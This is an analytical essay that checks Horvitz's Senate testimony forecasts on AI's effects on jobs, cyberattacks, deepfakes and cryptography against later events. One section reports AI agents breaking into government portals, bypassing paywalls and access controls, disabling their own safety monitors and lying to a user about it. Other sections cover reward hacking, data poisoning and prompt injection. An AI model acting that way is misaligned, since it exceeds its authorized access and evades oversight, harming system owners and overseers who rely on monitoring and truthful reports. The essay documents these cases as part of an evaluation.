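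Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, made this kind of comparison for AI. He used the Federal Reserve's large model of the US economy to compare the actual data-center boom with a continuation of the earlier trend. By the third quarter of 2026, data-center spending above trend had reached 1.3 percent of GDP, but about 1 percentage point of that went to imported equipment, which doesn't count toward American output. The boom had therefore raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent, or about 0.6 percent when the accompanying rise in share prices is included.

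In dollars, that is roughly $100 billion and $200 billion a year. McKinsey's figure would be about 6.5 percent of today's GDP, more than ten times the larger effect. The comparison gives only a sense of scale, because McKinsey counted all digital technology and Furman's simulation leaves out any productivity gains from using AI. Furman thinks such gains have begun but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

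The forecast about analyst jobs is easier to check. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 651,000 computer systems analysts and information security analysts in 2014, and about 704,000 in 2024. That is growth of 8 percent, less than half of what Horvitz told the senators to expect, although the bureau revised its job categories during that period. The number of systems analysts, the larger group, fell, while the number of security analysts more than doubled, from 83,000 to 183,000.

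The warning Horvitz quoted about two million unfilled manufacturing jobs is too vague to check, because nobody keeps a running count of jobs that employers never filled.

His own forecast, that AI would likely have significant influences on jobs and the economy, has come true for investment and wealth but not yet for jobs. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) found effects on the labor market that were "small and somewhat mixed". It reported that most firms still used AI lightly or not at all, and that the recent improvement in productivity probably had causes older than generative AI. Most of its analysis was completed in June 2026, so later changes could be missing. The influence on investment is obvious. Furman puts spending on data centers and their equipment at about $840 billion a year, and attributes about two-fifths of the gain in American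 share values since ChatGPT's release to seven companies.

The income gap narrowed, at least for a while, rather than widening as Horvitz expected. Autor, Dube and McGrew (2023), in *The Unexpected Compression*, found that pay rose fastest for the lowest-paid workers after the pandemic, which undid a sizable part of the growth in wage inequality since 1980. The pay advantage of a college degree also shrank. No large national retraining program had closed the skills gap, so the condition Horvitz attached to his forecast was more or less met. His mistake was understandable because he expected a long trend to continue, and AI may yet widen the income gap.

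### Agents that acted against instructions

Horvitz's safety warnings have held up better than his economic expectations. In a footnote he wrote that systems built in a laboratory can be "surprised by unexpected situations in the open world". Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four unusual variants of this problem, which occurred while the company was testing the hacking skills of its Claude models. The instructions said the exercise was a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the models online, and they broke into real organizations' systems.

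The company missed one of the four cases in its first search, which covered 141,000 transcripts. It then widened the search to 481 million and found nothing else as severe.

The case with the largest political effect happened in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from documents tabled in parliament. On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending without the usual safeguards. After failing to get non-public data from one government institute, it hacked into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurer, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August but did not notify the affected agency until 10 September, and the agency overlooked the email until the next day. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. Fortune's *'Expressed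 my disappointment'* (2026) reports that the prime minister still called the breach "fundamentally unacceptable".

By mid-October OpenAI had disclosed 19 such incidents, most of them from May or June, according to Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In one, an agent got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. In another, a model paid for something with a stranger's cryptocurrency after reasoning that the funds were "effectively abandoned". Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website or worked around a paywall. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal but cut off live web access for internal evaluations, according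 to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

This evidence clearly confirms that AI systems take unintended actions. It is less clear that these actions have been "costly", because the direct harm so far seems small. Most of the evidence comes from the companies, which choose what to disclose and can report only the incidents they find, so the true number is probably higher.

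One likely cause is "reward hacking", in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers didn't intend. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that Horvitz cited in his footnotes, discusses the problem. Forlini quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio making a similar point about OpenAI's agents. If an automated grader doesn't detect cheating, it rewards it, and training makes the system more likely to cheat again.

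Horvitz mentioned the fear that smart systems might "shift their own operating parameters and machinery", without saying whether he shared it. Two cases from October 2026 come close to this. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes an OpenAI agent that had earlier been told not to send messages while it searched a workplace chat, and took this as a reason to switch off automatic alerts to the security team. Another agent removed the monitor from a program it was moving, to match a reference version, and then told the user it hadn't removed it. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI had seen several other agents launch software with the monitoring off.

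OpenAI had no satisfying explanation. The agents may have followed instructions too literally or tended to evade oversight, and those problems would call for different remedies. The agents changed software that monitored them but did not rewrite the models that drove them, so the evidence supports only "partly borne out". The cases also raise a problem for Horvitz's recommendation of real-time monitoring to keep systems within limits, because monitoring works only if the system can't turn it off.

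### Fairness, privacy and persuasion

Horvitz expected fairness to matter more as AI advised on more high-stakes decisions. The clearest example comes from the type of hospital program he had praised. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined software that picked patients for extra care. The software predicted each patient's cost rather than how ill the patient was. Because hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, it passed over many Black patients. Correcting this would have raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

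On privacy, Staab and colleagues (2023) gave language models ordinary Reddit posts and asked them to guess facts such as the writer's location or income. In *Beyond Memorization* they report that the best model was right up to 85 percent of the time.

Horvitz's short warning about manipulation has held up very well. In the largest controlled study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss 707 political issues with 19 language models, and measured their agreement with a statement before and after. The conversations changed people's views. Extra training aimed at persuasion increased the models' persuasiveness by up to 51 percent, and the choice of instructions increased it by up to 27 percent. The more persuasive versions also made more false statements. Tailoring arguments to the individual mattered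 less, which is surprising because much of the worry about manipulation concerns personal data.

But people in such a study know that they are talking to a machine, and Horvitz claimed that the influence could go unnoticed. Jakesch and colleagues (2023) tested something closer to his claim in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. About 1,500 people wrote a short text on whether social media is good for society, some of them with a writing assistant the researchers had secretly set up to favor one side. The assistant changed what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards, and most of those who used it did not think its suggestions were slanted.

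Researchers at the University of Zurich went further with a field experiment. From late 2024, they ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The accounts posted more than a thousand comments over several months and sometimes posed as people with relevant personal experience. According to a draft of the results, they changed minds several times as often as human commenters did. The researchers decided not to publish after an outcry over the lack of consent, so the figure deserves caution. Horvitz had asked for more work to "study, detect, and monitor" this kind of activity, and the forum's moderators found out about the experiment only because the researchers told them.

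## How have the 2022 expectations held up?

Under the ten-year default, Horvitz's undated 2022 statements have until May 2032 to come true. Statements that have already come true can be scored now, while most of the others count as "not yet due" rather than as misses, which biases the results so far in his favor. So far, his expectations about attackers have held up well, and most of his expectations for defenders are still open. The table also includes the two claims from his 2016 paragraph on cybersecurity.

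| What Horvitz said | Kind | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers will likely adopt AI as a tool of the trade | Forecast | Borne out |
| Its use will start with sophisticated actors and spread rapidly | Forecast | Partly borne out |
| AI will improve the success, impact and scope of every existing kind of threat | Forecast | Partly borne out |
| Attackers could use AI to plan and carry out an attack on several systems | Possibility claim | Partly borne out |
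| AI can write code for attack as well as defense | Possibility claim | Borne out |
| Larger models show no leveling off "just yet" | Description that implies a forecast | Borne out |
| In ten years AI will sort alerts better, and people will still be needed | Forecast | Not yet due |
| Cybersecurity jobs will grow 33 percent from 2020 to 2030 | Borrowed estimate | Not yet due |
| Attacks on AI systems will keep increasing | Forecast | Borne out |
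| New kinds of automation can open new ways to attack (2016) | Possibility claim | Borne out |
| Attackers could corrupt training data (2016) | Possibility claim | Borne out |
| Live deepfake impostors could appear in video meetings | Possibility claim | Borne out |
| Fabricated people may hold persuasive conversations on their own | Possibility claim | Partly borne out |
| In the long run neither people nor AI will reliably detect fakes | Forecast | Partly borne out |
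| Large quantum computers will break current cryptography | Conditional forecast | Not yet due |

### Who used AI to attack, and how soon

Information about AI in real attacks stayed scarce for almost two years after the hearing. In February 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI named five groups linked to Russia, China, Iran and North Korea that had used OpenAI's models. The groups mostly wanted help with research, translation and ordinary programming, and the companies saw no new kinds of attack. Earlier, in July 2023, the security company SlashNext had described WormGPT, a chatbot sold on criminal forums and advertised as having no safeguards.

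In 2025 attackers began delegating the work of cyberattacks to AI. In August, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its model Claude to steal data from at least 17 organizations and extort them. In November, it reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to try to break into about 30 organizations. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, though only a few of the break-ins succeeded.

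By 2026 this was no longer unusual among the cases Anthropic chose to publish. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to Reuters, AI carried out or coordinated most of them, often with humans overseeing it, and one was a suspected Russia-linked espionage campaign. But CyberScoop quotes the company's warning that these cases "aren't typical misuse" and are the most notable it has found. They are therefore better evidence of what attackers can do with AI than of how often they do it.

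A broader sample comes from 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that 67.3 percent of them, or about 560 accounts, used AI to write malware. Together, the accounts used AI at every stage of an attack, from scouting a target to causing damage. Horvitz had written that it was "safe to assume" AI would improve the success of every existing kind of threat. The data confirm that attackers use AI widely, but not that it makes their attacks more successful, since a banned account may have achieved nothing.

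Phishing is one area where researchers have measured how often AI attacks succeed. For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding and colleagues sent emails to 101 people who had agreed to take part in a study. About 54 percent clicked on the link in messages that AI had researched and written, compared with 12 percent for generic messages. Messages by human experts did as well as the AI ones, but AI is far cheaper than an expert.

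Horvitz's forecast about the order of events is harder to confirm than the one about speed. Criminals and state groups seem to have started at about the same time, and the criminal extortion case came to light before the Chinese campaign. Sophisticated groups are better at hiding, and some can run their own models that no American company monitors, so they may have started earlier than anyone has documented. The spread was certainly rapid, with about two and a half years between state groups asking a chatbot for translations and AI running most of the operations in Anthropic's 2026 report.

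Horvitz was less right about how attackers would get their tools. He expected them to cooperate and sell tools to one another, and some did, but the most important tool was a general-purpose product that anyone could buy from a respectable company. Lohn came closer at the hearing, when he told the Senate Armed Services Committee that building models that can write fake text took "many, many geniuses" but using them took a few typed words. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion from accounts it had banned. It found that technical skill no longer separates the most dangerous users from the rest, and that how well they organize the AI's work matters more.

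Manchin also anticipated part of this in his opening statement. He said the Russian hackers behind the SolarWinds operation had compromised thousands of networks but could exploit only a limited number by hand, and that with AI they could exploit every one. Horvitz's scenario, in which AI plans and carries out an attack across several systems at once, has only partly come true. The Chinese campaign had many targets, but humans picked them and approved the main steps, and the aim was espionage. No one has documented an AI-planned attack that shut down several pieces of infrastructure at once.

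### Senator Kelly's question about attack code

Senator Kelly began by quoting a 2020 RAND study that Lohn had contributed to. The study found that machines could not yet find software flaws and patch or attack them as well as experienced humans could. Kelly later asked how soon someone would be able to give an AI system a set of requirements, "hit a button", and get powerful code for exploiting a vulnerability.

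Horvitz answered by citing Copilot, a Microsoft programming assistant then in private preview. He said it could generate code for both attack and defense, and that Microsoft had studied it before general release to make it safer in that respect. He added that automated code-writing systems were "surprisingly real these days", and nobody pressed him for a date.

The answer was about four years. In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit software flaws on its own, according to the company's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*. Anthropic at first gave the model only to selected organizations, so that they could secure their software. In June, the research institute Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found clear evidence of a jump in the ability to exploit flaws, which Kelly had asked about, and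 put the model about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. It could not tell how much the model helped in practice with finding flaws.

SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that a criminal group has since used AI to develop a working attack on a flaw unknown to the software's makers, and planned to use it on a mass scale. The flaw let an intruder bypass two-factor authentication in a popular administration tool. The group's mistakes probably hindered the plan, and the vendor has fixed the flaw. SiliconANGLE calls this the first confirmed case, but Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* says only that the company believes AI was used.

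Horvitz described the technology accurately and did not play down the danger. But Kelly had asked about timing, and "surprisingly real" could have meant one year or ten. The same subcommittee returned to the subject in March 2025. In the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence Cyber Capabilities* (2025), Jim Mitre of RAND asked what the government would do if a company announced, within a few years, a model equivalent to a million top programmers "at the touch of a button". He gave no firm date either, but he told the senators to plan for it.

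Horvitz was also right that improvement was not leveling off as models grew. Much larger models followed that were far better at programming, although later gains also owed a lot to new training methods. Lohn's doubt that anyone could afford to keep building larger models was reasonable in 2022, but companies have so far been able to pay for them.

### Defenders, alerts and jobs

In 2022, Horvitz told Kelly that AI would get better at sorting alerts over the next ten years. That period ends in May 2032, but the early signs favor his prediction. Microsoft reported in 2024 that experienced analysts who used its AI security assistant in a randomized trial worked 22 percent faster and were 7 percent more accurate. However, Microsoft was testing its own product, and the trial conditions were very different from those a real security team faces during a serious incident.

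There has been more progress on finding and fixing flaws. Lohn had suggested reviving DARPA's contest for automatic hacking systems, at a cost of tens of millions of dollars. DARPA ran a new contest from 2023 to 2025, this time asking teams to build AI systems that repair software. In the final round, the systems found 54 of the flaws the organizers had planted, and they patched 43 of those.

Finding flaws quickly helps only if people install the fixes, as Lohn had warned. In October 2026, PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70 percent of websites, needed emergency repairs to two critical flaws. Researchers had found them with the help of AI models before attackers did, but defenders still had to hurry. According to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026), news of the flaws leaked early, and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among those that temporarily limited access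 to their sites. SC Media UK reported on 26 October that attacks had succeeded against a researcher's decoy servers but that no one had reported mass exploitation.

Companies that build AI describe this as a temporary advantage. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) quotes an August letter whose signatories described a "defenders' window" for fixing weaknesses that have built up over years, and expected attacks to become more numerous and complicated within months. Intelligence agencies from the Five Eyes alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) had used similar language in June. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* quotes their statement that "The timeline is not years, it is months."

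Horvitz took the estimate of 33 percent job growth from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and it looks likely to come true early. The bureau counted about 141,000 information security analysts in 2020 and about 183,000 in 2024, an increase of almost 30 percent with six years left. AI could still reverse some of that growth before 2030. Horvitz also mistakenly wrote that the figure was "more than six times the national average". It was about four times the average, since the bureau expected total employment to grow by about 8 percent.

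In 2022 Horvitz cited an ISC2 estimate that the world was short 2.72 million cybersecurity workers, a problem he thought AI could help with. ISC2 put the shortage at about 4.8 million in 2024. ISC2 sells professional certifications, and its figure reflects how many more people the field says it needs, not how many vacancies employers are trying to fill. Still, the figure shows no sign that AI had eased the shortage by then.

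### Attacks on AI systems

Microsoft had a rough example of corrupted training data before Horvitz warned senators about the problem in 2016. In March of that year, eight months before the hearing, it had to withdraw its chatbot Tay within a day because users had taught it to produce abuse.

Language models made the problem larger, because their developers collect text from all over the web and can't check most of it. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly et al., 2025) reports that planting about 250 documents in the training data was enough to make models of several sizes produce gibberish whenever a chosen phrase appeared in the prompt. The number hardly changed even when the model was more than twenty times larger and had been trained on far more text. People had generally assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the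 data, which would make large models safer, but they would have no such advantage if a fixed number of documents is enough.

It is less clear how much of this happens outside laboratories. In March 2025 NewsGuard, which rates news sites, found that ten leading chatbots repeated claims from a Russian propaganda network a third of the time when asked about them. *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?* (Alyukov and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar test that found repetition in only about 5 percent of answers. It attributes the repetition mostly to a lack of better sources on obscure topics rather than to successful manipulation. The 2016 statement claimed only that such attacks were possible, so it holds up either way.

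In 2022 Horvitz predicted that attacks on AI systems would continue to increase. No one publishes a reliable count, but the range of attacks has clearly grown. The most important new kind is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or an email that an AI system will later read. The name dates from September 2022, four months after Horvitz testified. Prompt injection is closest to the adversarial examples he described, but it does not fit neatly into any of his four kinds of attack. In 2025 researchers found that a single email could make Microsoft's own AI assistant for office work reveal private data, without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers. The danger grows as companies let AI agents take actions, because a deceived agent can take harmful actions as well as give wrong answers.

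Model stealing, another of his four kinds, has become a commercial and diplomatic dispute. Reuters reports that Anthropic accused Chinese AI firms of trying to extract and copy Claude's abilities. The firms allegedly used one model's answers to train another, a broader practice than the one Horvitz described. This can copy much of what the first model does without revealing its inner workings.

Lohn predicted that attacks would come as soon as AI systems proved their value on the battlefield. There is too little public evidence to say whether he was right, and militaries have good reasons not to publish any.

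### Deepfakes and the provenance remedy

The best-known deepfake fraud differs slightly from what Horvitz described. In early 2024 a Hong Kong employee of the engineering firm Arup paid about $25 million to fraudsters after a video conference in which every other participant was fake. But the police said the fraudsters seemed to have prepared the video in advance, so the impostors were not really interactive.

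A better example came that September, when Senator Ben Cardin of Maryland, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, joined a live video call with someone who looked and sounded like Dmytro Kuleba, until recently Ukraine's foreign minister. Cardin became suspicious when the caller asked politically loaded questions, and ended the call. The caller was very close to the impostor Horvitz had described a little over two years earlier.

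Horvitz had also warned that a synthetic voice could fool a system that identifies people by their speech. In 2023 a reporter for Vice used one to get into his own bank account. The autonomous version, a fabricated person who needs no controller, is already on sale. Several companies offer video avatars that use a language model to hold live conversations. Well-documented cases of such an avatar deceiving someone on its own are harder to find, so "partly borne out" seems fair.

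Horvitz was right that people would struggle to detect deepfakes. *Human Performance in Detecting Deepfakes* (Diel and colleagues, 2024) combined 56 studies and found that participants judged correctly about 55 percent of the time, not reliably better than guessing. Software does better on familiar fakes but much worse on new ones. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on fakes that had circulated online, and the freely available ones performed 45 to 50 percent worse than on older tests. Commercial detectors did better but did not match expert analysts. Because of the experts' results, his expectation does not count as fully "borne out", and he was speaking of the long run in any case.

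The provenance records that Horvitz proposed as a remedy have spread since he testified. Most of the large technology companies have joined the coalition behind the C2PA standard. Leica, Sony and Nikon make cameras that can sign images, and in 2025 Google began to sign every photo taken with its newest Pixel phone. OpenAI and Adobe attach records to images that their AI tools produce.

Provenance records often don't reach viewers once a file is posted online, because many platforms remove them when they process it. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video with a provenance record to eight social platforms, and only YouTube gave viewers any sign that it was artificial, in an easily missed note. Signing can also fail. In September 2025 Nikon suspended its service and revoked its certificates after someone showed that one of its cameras would sign an image that was not genuine.

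Partial adoption also limits what a viewer can infer from a missing signature. Suppose a share *s* of genuine photos carry a valid signature and fakes never do. A missing signature then multiplies the odds that a photo is fake by 1/(1 − *s*). The odds rise by only about 5 percent if 5 percent of genuine photos are signed, but twentyfold if 95 percent are. Most of the benefit comes when adoption is nearly complete, so signing can make good progress and still be of little use to an ordinary viewer.

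Congress did not take his advice on legislation. A Senate committee approved the Deepfake Task Force Act in 2021, but the bill expired with that Congress in January 2023. In 2025 Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which requires platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including deepfakes. Horvitz had not discussed this serious harm, and the act does not address provenance.

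### Cryptography

When Rounds asked the witnesses how quantum computing differs from AI, Horvitz told the Senate Armed Services Committee that quantum computers were "a very different thing", suited to special problems such as factoring large numbers. He said that once they existed at scale, they would be able to break current cryptographic protections, but he gave no date. No quantum computer can do this yet, so his statement cannot yet be tested.

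AI exposed weaknesses in some of the same protections before quantum computers did. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. A quantum computer would be a new kind of machine for solving the hard mathematical problems on which encryption relies, whereas these weaknesses are in the mathematics itself and, as the companies note, "have always existed". The companies say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public, and they have not named the algorithms or published their methods.

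They had told the American government first. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces the National Security Agency's warning of 2 December, in which the agency lists the new discoveries "alongside the existing concerns about quantum computing" and urges operators of national security systems to replace their cryptography faster. Adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. British officials confirmed the discovery and also saw no immediate threat. Microsoft and seven other companies called for the switch. Matthew Prince, who heads the internet company Cloudflare and had been briefed, suggested that "post-AI" might be a better name for the new standards than "post-quantum".

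The replacements are also open to question. In July 2026, according to Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview helped researchers seriously weaken HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that outsiders can easily check a result like this because the attack runs in a few hours on a weaker version of the scheme. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that later work left Anthropic "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics behind two of the new government standards, although it found no practical way to break them. Otto links the NSA's warning to that work, but Anthropic and OpenAI say the weaknesses they reported are unrelated to the warning and do not affect the new standards.

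Horvitz described what AI could do for attackers but did not name it as a threat to encryption, and neither did the other two witnesses. He never said that quantum computers were the only threat, so he left out a danger but did not make a failed forecast. The warning about quantum computers was still useful. In December 2022 Congress told federal agencies to list the systems that a quantum computer could break and to plan their replacement, and those lists are a good place to start now that AI has made the work more urgent.
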